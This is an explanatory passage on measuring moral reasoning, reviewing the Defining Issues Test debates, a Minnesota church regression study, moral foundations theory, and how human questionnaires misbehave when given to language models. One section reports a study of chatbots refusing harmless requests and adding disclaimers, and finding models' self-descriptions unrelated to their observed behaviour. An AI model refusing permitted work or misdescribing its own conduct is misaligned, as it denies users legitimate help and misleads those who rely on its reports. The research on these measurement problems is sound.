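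Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tested this by having 75 politically active students and graduates complete a measure of moral reasoning twice, once from their own political perspective and once from a contrasting one. He interpreted the results as support for Emler. If a conservative can raise her score by answering as a radical would, she must already recognize the higher-stage considerations, and her own lower score reflects what she values. The DIT is meant only to detect which considerations a person prefers. But it is harder to call one preference more advanced than another if people can switch between them at will.

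Rest's side accepts that moral reasoning and ideology are related. Narvaez and colleagues cite a review of 37 significant associations between DIT scores and liberal attitudes, most of them correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. Correlations in that range mean that 16% to 36% of the variation in one measure goes with variation in the other. Rest and colleagues compare this with height and weight, which are correlated but clearly different things. They explain the link by arguing that people who move from maintaining norms to postconventional thinking stop giving authorities unquestioning support, and so tend to find liberal positions more congenial. *Moral Judgment, Personality, and Attitude to Authority in Early and Late Adolescence* reports that DIT scores were unrelated to young people's attitudes to their mother, their father, the police or the government, which fits this explanation poorly.

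A correlation of 0.60 alone also can't rule out that the DIT and a political questionnaire measure mostly the same thing, because scores on both are noisy. Two tests of exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.7, would correlate at only about 0.7.

Rest and colleagues also drew on more than 40,000 completed tests, dividing respondents into those with one dominant schema and those with a mixture. People with a mixture more often said they couldn't decide what the character should do, and their ratings agreed less well with their rankings. This was true even of people midway between maintaining norms and postconventional thinking, who were on average older and better educated than people firmly in the maintaining-norms group. A simple scale from political right to left doesn't predict that people in the middle will be less decisive and consistent. But people with mixed political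 commitments might hesitate too, so the result counts against Emler's view but doesn't refute it.

Emler later narrowed his claim. According to Rest and colleagues, he now held that stage 4 considerations reflect left-right attitudes, while stage 5 considerations reflect something else. This concession mattered because the P score counts only postconventional choices. But each respondent has only 60 points to assign. A conservative who gives many of them to stage 4 considerations for political reasons will have fewer left for the others, so politics could still lower the P score indirectly.

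### Two churches in Minnesota

Narvaez and colleagues tested whether the P score measures only politics. If it does, it should add little to a prediction of people's opinions that already includes their politics and religion.

For their first study, the researchers chose two congregations in the same neighbourhood of the Twin Cities, each with about 300 members. One belonged to the liberal United Church of Christ (UCC), and the other was American Baptist and had a conservative reputation. They mailed questionnaires to 100 randomly chosen members of each and paid them five dollars. Of the 167 people who replied, 96 gave complete and consistent answers, 50 of them Baptists. The researchers dropped the rest, most of whom were over 60.

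Participants rated their own political conservatism from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative). They also completed a 15-item questionnaire on literal Christian belief, such as whether Jesus was born of a virgin, which measured religious fundamentalism on a scale from 15 to 75. The P score measured moral reasoning. The researchers also asked how central religion was to each person's life.

The Attitudes Toward Human Rights Inventory has 40 statements on subjects including abortion, euthanasia, free speech, the rights of gay people and of the accused, women's roles, and religion in schools. Ten are platitudes that nearly everyone accepts. The other 30 are contentious, such as the claim that laws should regulate religious cults from Asia. Scores run from 40 to 200, and a high score means strong support for civil liberties.

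The UCC members averaged 149.72 and the Baptists 128.42. The two congregations differed significantly on 23 of the 40 statements, including those on abortion and euthanasia. The Baptists had slightly more education, the reverse of the usual pattern, so education can't explain why the UCC members were more liberal.

To combine the predictors, Narvaez and colleagues used multiple regression. This method finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the predictors as close as possible to people's actual scores. Religious centrality added nothing and they dropped it, which suggests that literal belief was more important for these opinions than how devout a person was. With $C$ for conservatism, $F$ for fundamentalism and $P$ for the P score, the predicted opinion score was

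$$\hat{Y} = k - 4.92\,C - 0.63\,F + 0.59\,P,$$

where $k$ is a constant. For two people with the same politics and religion whose P scores differ by 10 points, the formula predicts opinion scores 5.9 points apart.

The usual measure of how well a regression predicts is the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (Y_i - \bar{Y})^2}.$$

The denominator is the total squared error from guessing the average score $\bar{Y}$ for everybody, and the numerator is the squared error left after using the formula. An $R^2$ of 0 means the formula is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts every score exactly. Here $R$ was 0.79 and $R^2$ was 62%. A person's church alone explained 27%, and it added almost nothing once the three measures were in the formula.

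The table shows a rough split of the gap between the congregations, found by multiplying the difference on each predictor by its weight. This split is calculated from the published averages, and Narvaez and colleagues do not report it.

| | Baptist average | UCC average | Difference | Weight | Points of the opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political conservatism | 3.88 | 3.09 | 0.79 | 4.92 | 3.9 |
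| Religious fundamentalism | 71.90 | 51.59 | 20.31 | 0.63 | 12.8 |
| P score | 32.44 | 41.72 | 9.28 | 0.59 | 5.5 |
| Total | | | | | 22.2 |

The formula predicts a gap of 22.2 points, close to the 21.3 the researchers observed. With these weights, differences in ideology, mostly religious, account for about three-quarters of the predicted gap, and differences in moral reasoning account for the other quarter.

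A regression tends to fit its own sample too well because its weights also adjust to chance features of the data. Narvaez and colleagues therefore ran a second study, giving the same questionnaires to students at a public university, 62 of whom gave complete and consistent answers. A new regression on the students' answers explained 68% of the variance. Applying the weights from the church sample unchanged was a stricter test, and they still explained 59%.

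The overall prediction carried over to the students much better than the individual weights did. Among the students, the weight on political conservatism nearly doubled to 9.59, while the weights on fundamentalism and the P score fell to 0.29 and 0.31. With these weights, politics would account for 7.6 points of the gap between the two churches, fundamentalism for 5.9 and moral reasoning for 2.9. Politics would be the largest part instead of the smallest, and the three parts would add up to about 5 points less than the real gap.

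### How much the studies support

Both samples were small, and the researchers picked the churches because they expected them to disagree. Choosing groups from opposite ends of a scale spreads out the scores and tends to make predictors look stronger. In *DIT2*, Rest and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more varied sample of 154 people, from ninth-graders to graduate students, and the three measures together explained only about a third of the variance. The weights from the church sample, applied unchanged, explained nearly as much. Selection can't fully explain the drop, since nobody had picked the earlier students for their views. The combination has predicted opinions in every sample so far, but 62% seems towards the high end of what to expect.

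Rest and colleagues also write that moral judgment had the largest weight in all four regressions, but this doesn't match the published figures for the first student sample. After adjustment for the different scales, politics had a weight of 0.52 and the P score had a weight of 0.27.

The predictors also overlap. In the church study, the P score alone correlated at 0.65 with opinions and so explained 42% of the variance. Fundamentalism alone explained 40% and political conservatism 34%. These add up to far more than the 62% they explain together, because they predict much of the same variance. One can calculate from the published statistics that leaving out the P score would lower the explained variance by about 12 percentage points, leaving out fundamentalism by 11, and leaving out politics by 3. The remaining 36 points or so are shared between predictors. Moral reasoning's share is therefore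 42% if it is counted first and 12% if it is counted last, much as the split between data and reasoning in the invented corpus example depended on the order. Among the students, the same calculation gives about 6 points for the P score and 21 for politics.

Even the 12 points may not all be due to moral reasoning. The measure of politics was a single question with five possible answers, and two people who both choose "4" can have quite different politics. If P scores pick up some of that difference, its effect will appear in the regression as an effect of moral reasoning. Narvaez and colleagues considered using a list of policy questions, which would have been more precise but too similar to the outcome. Emler's best remaining reply is probably that P scores pick up these political differences, and a regression with one rough measure of ideology can't rule that out.

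The inventory used as the outcome will also naturally correlate with ideology because of how its items were chosen. Irene Getz, who wrote the inventory and co-wrote the 1999 paper, began with 112 contentious statements and kept the 30 that best separated a civil-liberties group from a group that supported such liberties selectively. The inventory also shares subject matter with the DIT, whose stories include the doctor with the dying patient and a headmaster who may stop a student newspaper. Although the DIT scores considerations and the inventory scores positions, a person with strong feelings about free speech could carry them into both.

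The DIT's content may also favour liberals. Its definition of postconventional thinking admits conservative philosophers but excludes any ethics that rests on a claim to know God's will and treats that claim as beyond debate. Some of the negative relation between P scores and fundamentalism therefore follows from the definition. Rest and colleagues also cite a 1992 charge by Richards and Davison that the test misclassifies dozens of items for religious conservatives. They reply that the items group together as expected in a sample of more than 44,000. This shows that the grouping works for respondents in general, but it could still fail for a minority of them.

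Finally, none of this establishes what causes what. Narvaez and colleagues think that ideology and moral reasoning develop together and influence each other. A person who has just come to see the need for social order may be drawn to a religion with clear rules, and a religion that forbids questioning may then keep that person from postconventional thinking. They deny that conservatives are liberals who haven't finished developing. Their account fits the data, but so would one in which people adopt their opinions first and then learn which considerations go with them. Rest's team reports that classes in which students discuss dilemmas raise DIT scores moderately. An experiment with such classes could help decide between the two accounts by testing whether opinions on human rights also shift, and whether they do so without any change in politics or religion.

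### Moral foundations theory

Another criticism of the Kohlberg tradition is that it defines morality too narrowly. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) argue that psychologists had limited morality to justice, rights and welfare, which leaves out much of what conservatives and many people outside the West care about. Their moral foundations theory has five kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first two protect individuals, while the other three bind people into groups and roles. According to the theory, everyone is born with a preliminary form of all five, which upbringing and culture then revise.

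Graham and colleagues tested the theory in four ways. In the first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations, such as whether someone had been denied their rights, were to their decisions about right and wrong. The other studies used judgments of moral statements, the amount of money people would want to violate a foundation, and the words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Each time, liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more evenly.

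On this view, a Baptist who gives great weight to authority has a broader set of moral concerns than a UCC member, and may be no less developed. The P score can't capture this difference, because giving points to one consideration leaves fewer for the others. Suppose two people care equally about a fair basis for cooperation, but the second cares just as much about upholding the law. If the first gives all four ranks in a dilemma to postconventional questions, which concern fair cooperation, and the second alternates between questions about the law and postconventional ones, starting with the law, the first earns 10 points and the second 4. The second person's lower score would reflect an extra concern, not a failure to understand the postconventional questions.

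Rest and colleagues could reply that conservatives can defend authority in postconventional terms by arguing that it serves ideals the whole community shares. They could add that moral foundations theory describes which concerns people have, but not how well they reason about them, so it doesn't by itself explain why P scores rise during college.

The evidence for the theory also has weaknesses. In the first study, liberals outnumbered conservatives 902 to 264, and answers to the three questions on authority were only weakly related (internal consistency 0.39). Graham and colleagues also caution that the ratings show people's theories about their own moral judgment, which may differ from how they actually judge. The researchers kept openly partisan topics out of the questions, but someone who has learned to be a conservative may also have learned to say that authority matters, so Emler's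 objection to the DIT applies here too.

Rest's team would attribute the 5.5 points that go with the P score in the church data to moral reasoning. Graham and colleagues could attribute at least part of them to a disagreement between the congregations about which concerns are moral. The DIT can't distinguish these readings, because a person who doesn't understand a consideration can get the same score as one who understands it but ranks another higher.

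## Do questionnaires built for people measure the same thing in models?

Psychologists still disagree about what the Defining Issues Test measures even in people. A language model can complete any questionnaire, since a questionnaire is only text, but its score may not mean what the same score means for a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving models such tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

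### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

A test is reliable if its scores are consistent, for example when people take it twice or take two versions of it. It has construct validity if it measures the trait its makers intended. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid if it consistently measures something else. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as respect for authority directly, so they look for indirect evidence of validity. They check whether scores correlate with scores on tests of related traits and predict what people do outside the test.

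Models can be inconsistent in ways that people aren't. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends checking separately whether a score stays stable when the same prompt is repeated, when the wording changes, and when the settings or model version change. Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests to a commercial model can return different answers. Lin also cites a study in which models' moral judgments changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

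To compare two populations, psychologists use a statistical model of how respondents answer. It treats the trait as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of answers. For item $i$,

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the answer and $\xi$ is the respondent's trait level. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points by which the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, the intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Suppose an item on obeying the law has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.5 in people. Someone with a trait level of 4 will answer 3 on average. If the intercept in models is 2, a model with the same trait level will answer 4, and will seem to respect the law more than the person does.

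A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers, whichever population they come from. Researchers usually test for it in steps.

| Step | What must be the same in both populations | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure of the answers, but no scores |
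| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations and regression weights |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that under metric invariance, a one-unit increase in the trait means the same thing in each group, so regression weights can be compared. Comparing averages also requires scalar invariance, because averages depend on the intercepts too, as in the example about obeying the law. Questionnaire answers usually come in a few ordered steps, so Lin asks for a related condition on the thresholds between neighbouring answers.

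A researcher repeating the Minnesota church studies on models would need metric invariance to find out whether moral reasoning has the same weight in models' opinions as in people's. The researcher would also need scalar invariance to put a model's scores into the formula for the two churches, or to claim that a model reasons better than the average graduate student.

### How a habit of agreeing can look like an opinion

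A response bias is a tendency to answer in a particular way regardless of the item's content, such as picking one end of a scale or one labelled option. In people, the best-known form is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect.

Suppose a model has a neutral view of authority, which is 3 on a five-point scale of agreement, but adds one point of agreement to every answer. It answers 4 to "People should obey those in authority" and also to the reverse-worded item "People should feel free to disobey those in authority". If all the items are forward-worded, like the first one, the model scores 4 and appears to support authority. If half are reverse-worded, the researcher subtracts the answers to those from 6, so each 4 becomes a 2. The model then scores $(4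 + 2)/2 = 3$, which is its actual view.

A balanced scale can still mislead. A model that answered 4 to every item, regardless of content, would also score 3, the midpoint. Sühr and colleagues point out that average human scores on personality tests are often near the midpoint too (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample), so a model that ignores the questions can look human. Near the ends of the scale, balancing also fails to cancel out a model's tendency to agree. Suppose this tendency raises each answer by one point where possible. A model with the strongest possible support for authority already answers 5 to forward-worded items and can't go higher, but it answers 2 instead of 1 to reverse-worded ones, so it scores 4.5 instead of 5.

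No single correction for a lean towards "yes" or "no" will work for every model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun tested 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to lean towards "yes". The paper's own tests found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", including recent reasoning models. Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's lean by giving it an input with no content, and then adjust for it.

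### What separates models on a personality test

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They tested 56 models trained to follow instructions, 46 with public weights and 10 proprietary. The models took a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with each item presented in a fresh conversation. The comparison group for this inventory was 20,993 people who had already completed it. The models also took 24 measures of willingness to take risks, which included questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Their results on these were compared with those of 1,507 people.

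The researchers described the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias, and $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward-worded item and $-1$ for a reverse-worded one. Without the error, a respondent's average answer is $\theta_i + b_i$ on forward-worded items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ on reverse-worded ones before recoding. The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation $\rho$ will be positive. The share of the differences that comes from bias is

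$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait across respondents.

The correlations ran from −0.69 (agreeableness) to −0.82 (neuroticism) in people, and from +0.61 (agreeableness) to +0.81 (extraversion) in models. Response bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out reverse-worded items that contained a negation, which models sometimes mishandle, made almost no difference.

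Better models had less bias but still had some. Among the models with public weights, bias fell only slightly as size increased, and the decrease was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, explains the result.

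The bias also makes tests look more reliable than they are. A common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is high when the answers to a test's items rise and fall together across respondents. On tests with few or no reverse-worded items, the models produced alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a good test. On balanced tests, the correlation between items fell to about zero. Across all 29 measures, tests with a larger share of reversed items had less consistent answers, and this relationship was much stronger in models ($r = -0.95$) than in people ($r = -0.41$). A published alpha for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were reversed.

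The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, and doesn't mean that most of any one model's answer is bias. If every model held the same view equally firmly, that view would explain none of the differences between them, and bias could account for nearly all of those differences. Meyer and colleagues found most models close to neutral on the personality traits, but a shared view is more plausible on moral questions, since all six models Opper questioned voted yes on assisted dying. A similar figure for a moral questionnaire would be a good reason not to rank models by their scores, but it wouldn't show that they have no moral opinions.

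### Do moral test scores match what models do?

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested morality, which Meyer and colleagues did not. The study gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two established questionnaires on sexism and racism, and ran each five times.

When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. But when they listed the answer options in reverse order, most models were noticeably inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test. A habit of picking the first option would have this effect, because that option is "strongly disagree" in one version and "strongly agree" in the other.

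The scores did relate to one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism ($r_s = 0.47$), and those that gave more weight to authority scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection ($r_s = 0.43$). Models that gave more weight to fairness scored lower on hostile sexism ($r_s = -0.37$). A habit of agreeing with items could produce the first two correlations, but most items are worded so that agreeing raises the score, so the same habit should have made the third correlation positive too. The content of the items therefore probably had some influence on the answers.

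Jung and colleagues then compared each score with the models' behaviour. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to an American city. For morality, they advised people on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured each moral foundation. The correlations between test scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters for women were full of praise for their warmth. Within model families, larger models tended to score better on the racism test but behave worse when recommending neighbourhoods.

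The researchers suggest that blunt questionnaire items may trigger a model's training against offensive answers, while a request for a letter doesn't. This explains the results for sexism and racism better than those for morality, since a statement such as "It can never be right to kill a human being" is hardly offensive. The evidence on morality is also limited to one type of task and 16 models, after one was excluded because it couldn't follow the instructions. With so few models, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.25 in either direction, so a modest relation between moral scores and advice remains possible.

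Other studies of morals and values also found weak links. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases, and another in which models' answers varied too little and were only weakly related to things they should have been related to. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites STONIC, a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with what the same models wrote about particular situations and found a median correlation of 0.04.

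How far Meyer and colleagues' results extend to a moral test depends on its format. A habit of agreeing will raise the score on any questionnaire where agreeing always adds to the score. People's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire seem to reflect this habit in part too. To describe those answers well, Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, had to include a general factor, which they label partly as acquiescence. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the bias was about 70% larger for risk than for personality, so neither figure is a safe guess for morality.

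A model can't raise its P score on the Defining Issues Test by rating everything as important, because the score depends on rankings. But if a model tends to rank the first consideration highest, its score will depend on the order of the list. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the considerations.

### Models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Researchers also ask models to answer as if they were particular people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models this way. They used a survey of 68 questions that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered about change in their organization, their engagement with their work, and their performance. Each model was given profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and job but none of their answers, and had to complete the survey as each person.

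Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 on their similarity to the human data, combining measures such as the spread of answers and the correlations between items. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted only to data from the other 163 employees, without a language model, scored 0.82. The 100 people's real answers scored 0.89. A simple classifier could tell the models' answers from human ones almost perfectly.

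Even so, the models got some group differences roughly right. Changing a profile from an ordinary employee to a manager, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, while the real difference between the groups was 0.46. But the models used too little of the scale, and the relations between their answers differed from those in people's. On four of seven paths where people showed no indirect effect of one trait on another, the models' answers showed a significant one. When the researchers trained a regression on the models' answers and tested it on real people, it did worse than guessing the average ($R^2 = -0.14$), while one trained on human answers reached 0.28. A regression on models' moral opinions could likewise find a relation between ideology and moral reasoning that doesn't exist in people.

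These results concern workplace attitudes and role-play, so they are weak evidence about the opinions a model gives as itself, but they are more relevant to the problem of testing for invariance. To estimate loadings and intercepts, a researcher needs many respondents who differ from one another, and it isn't clear whether one model counts as a single respondent or a whole population. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis for this reason. Giving one model many personas produces a sample, but the result may depend on which personas the researcher chooses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried an approximate test of invariance but left it out of their scoring because the statistical models didn't fit reliably. A simpler comparison suggests that some language models would fail at the first step. For 10 of the 37 models, the grouping of the work engagement questions was no closer to the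 human pattern than shuffled questions would be.

### Should researchers keep using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop giving models personality tests built for people. Psychologists estimated the tests' loadings and intercepts in people, and these may not hold for models. The traits themselves may not carry over either, since psychologists defined them by studying creatures with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues also argue that no result of the usual comparisons would count against the claim that a model has a personality. If its score is close to the human average, researchers can call it human-like, and if the score is far away, they can say it has a different personality. They prefer tests based on the ways models actually differ, and experiments that aren't possible with people, such as controlling what a model is trained on.

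In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The groups were stable, with alphas of at least 0.93.

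Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models rated all 2,500. The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well ($r = 0.51$ on average), but the models' self-reports had almost no relation to the human ratings ($r = 0.09$). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed much of a match ($r = 0.40$), though with 25 models even this could be chance. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap, since the ratings were reliable enough for correlations of 0.55 or more to show up.

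So writing new items doesn't solve the problem if the test still asks models to describe themselves. On responsiveness, models' self-reports also correlated much more strongly with ratings from language-model judges than with ratings from people ($r = 0.53$ against 0.18). Researchers who checked a questionnaire only against language-model judges could conclude that it works even if its results disagree with people's ratings.

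Didenko and colleagues measured models' choices rather than their self-descriptions. Their test, *GYROval*, gives a model short scenarios with two defensible choices and counts how often it picks the more secular or the more self-expressive one. Across 20 models, changing the topic or the model's assigned role could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. The order also held across languages and temperatures in the 11 models tested for this. These results are reasonable support for ranking models by how secular their choices are, but not for saying how secular any one model is.

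Lin takes a middle position and proposes keeping the human concepts but rewriting the tests. Lin says researchers should remove anything that presupposes a body or a life history, replace self-descriptions with concrete situations, and paraphrase well-known items that a model may have memorized. They should also use more modest names for what they find in models, such as "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness", until someone shows that it is equivalent to the human trait. Lin would not allow comparisons between average human and model scores before a test of invariance, which checks whether the questionnaire measures the same trait in both. But Lin also warns against giving up on a trait too soon when a model's answers don't have the expected structure, because the questionnaire may be the wrong method.

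For moral opinions, Lin's position seems the most reasonable. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a model, but users do ask chatbots whether assisted dying should be legal, and the answer matters even if it doesn't reflect a human-like trait. Sühr and colleagues' objection is stronger when researchers add up such answers and call the total a moral foundation or a level of moral development.

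### Strict invariance often fails between people too

Defenders of using human tests on models can reply that few such tests would meet the strictest standard even among people. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and found no personality instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. They warn against comparing average personality between cultures, but they don't suggest that people in some cultures lack personality traits.

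Moral questionnaires can also fail to show measurement invariance, meaning that they measure the same thing in different groups of people. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave 1,496 students a short Dutch version of the questionnaire. The answers didn't fit the theory's five foundations, and the questionnaire failed even a weak test of invariance between men and women. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* found only configural invariance among health professionals in California, France and China, which means that the questions grouped into the same factors in each place. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), however, argues that measurement invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparing cultures.

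A less demanding option is to look for moral items that work the same way in people and models, and base comparisons on those. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* found that a five-item scale failed the strict tests, but that average scores became comparable once one item's intercept could differ between groups.

The reply does show that a failed invariance test is weak evidence that models lack moral views, but it doesn't make comparisons between models and people any more reliable. A questionnaire that works differently for male and female students in Belgium is unlikely to work the same way for people and chatbots. People and models may also fail the test in different ways. Models that agreed with forward-worded items tended to agree with the reversed ones too, whereas people in Meyer and colleagues' sample tended to disagree with the reversed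 ones, as they should if they are responding to the content.

Comparing a model with itself avoids part of the problem. If a researcher asks the same model about assisted dying with thinking mode off and then on, any response bias that stays the same will cancel out, except near the ends of the scale. But reasoning or another stage of training could also change the bias. The researcher should therefore ask the model how much it agrees that assisted dying should be legal and how much it agrees that it should be banned. The two ratings will move in opposite directions if the model's stance has changed, and in the same direction if only its habit of agreeing has changed.

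## Can a model's opinions be split into ideology and moral reasoning?

Politics, religious belief and moral reasoning together explained 62% of the variation in opinions on human rights among members of the two Minnesota churches. To repeat that study on language models, researchers would have to measure all three and decide what counts as a separate respondent. Many researchers have measured models' politics, but fewer have measured models' moral reasoning, starting in 2023 with the Defining Issues Test (DIT).

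### Early scores on the Defining Issues Test

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, tested seven models, the weakest being GPT-3 and the strongest GPT-4. They used five of the six original dilemmas and wrote four new ones, including one about a software engineer who must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing an urgent bug that threatens customers' privacy. They left out the sixth original dilemma, about a doctor whose dying patient asks for a fatal dose, because most of the models did not answer it. They presented each dilemma in 48 versions, combining eight orders of the 12 considerations with all six orders of the possible verdicts, to reduce the effect of any preference for a position in the list.

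GPT-4's P score was 55.7. Tanmay and colleagues cite typical scores of 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. They put five of the other models at the level of college students or average adults. GPT-3 scored 29.8 and often ranked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, whatever their content.

Ranking the considerations at random would give a score of 30.6 on these nine dilemmas, about the same as senior high-school students and only 25 points below GPT-4. A score of 30 can therefore come from a teenager who cares most about rules and relationships, or from a model that isn't responding to the content at all.

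The scores also depend on language. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the nine dilemmas into five other languages and tested three of the models on them. The table gives the P scores.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
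| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | not tested |

GPT-4's score is 13 points lower in Hindi than in English, which shouldn't happen if the score reflects a settled way of thinking about right and wrong. The drop more likely comes from GPT-4's weaker Hindi. ChatGPT did worse than random ranking in Hindi, and Llama 2 sometimes replied in English to prompts in Swahili or Chinese.

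Even in English, GPT-4's score ranged from 30.7 on whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led a good life to 87.1 on whether a principal should stop a student newspaper, so its average is a poor predictor of how it will handle any one question. A model's verdict also did not reliably indicate its score. On whether to hire a member of a minority in a prejudiced community, all three models favoured hiring in every language, but the considerations they ranked highest mostly concerned personal interests rather than principle. This might happen if the models had absorbed the verdict directly from their training data.

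In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) changed both ChatGPT's verdict on a dilemma and its reasons. ChatGPT scored 45.8 on a shorter version of the DIT, at the 40th percentile of a sample of 1,596 undergraduates, and recommended reporting the escaped prisoner. Han then asked it to draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which defends breaking unjust laws, and to reconsider the case in light of them. ChatGPT now opposed reporting him, and its reasons changed from upholding the law to rehabilitation and mercy. The new considerations may have led to the new verdict, or ChatGPT may only have followed a hint, since the letter favours one side and Han had asked ChatGPT to apply it. A second conversation using a text that defends obedience would have helped to show how easily the verdict changes.

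### Principled language without principled reasoning?

In the DIT, a model ranks considerations that someone else has written, whereas *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examines the arguments that models write themselves. The study gave 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas such as Heinz's theft, the trolley problem and a broken promise. Each dilemma came with three different prompts, one that posed it directly, one that told the model to reason step by step, and one that told it to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage of Kohlberg's theory.

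| Kohlberg's stage | Models' responses | Typical human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (punishment) | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 (personal gain) | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 (being a good friend or relative) | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 (law and social order) | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 (rights and agreements) | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 (universal principles) | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 make up 86% of the models' responses but about 20% of the human ones. The models' average stage varied little across prompts, dilemmas and models. It was 5.20 for direct questions, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the philosopher prompt, and these differences were not statistically significant. Across dilemmas it ranged from 5.28 to 5.61. Larger models tended to score higher, but all 13 models averaged between 5.00 and 6.00.

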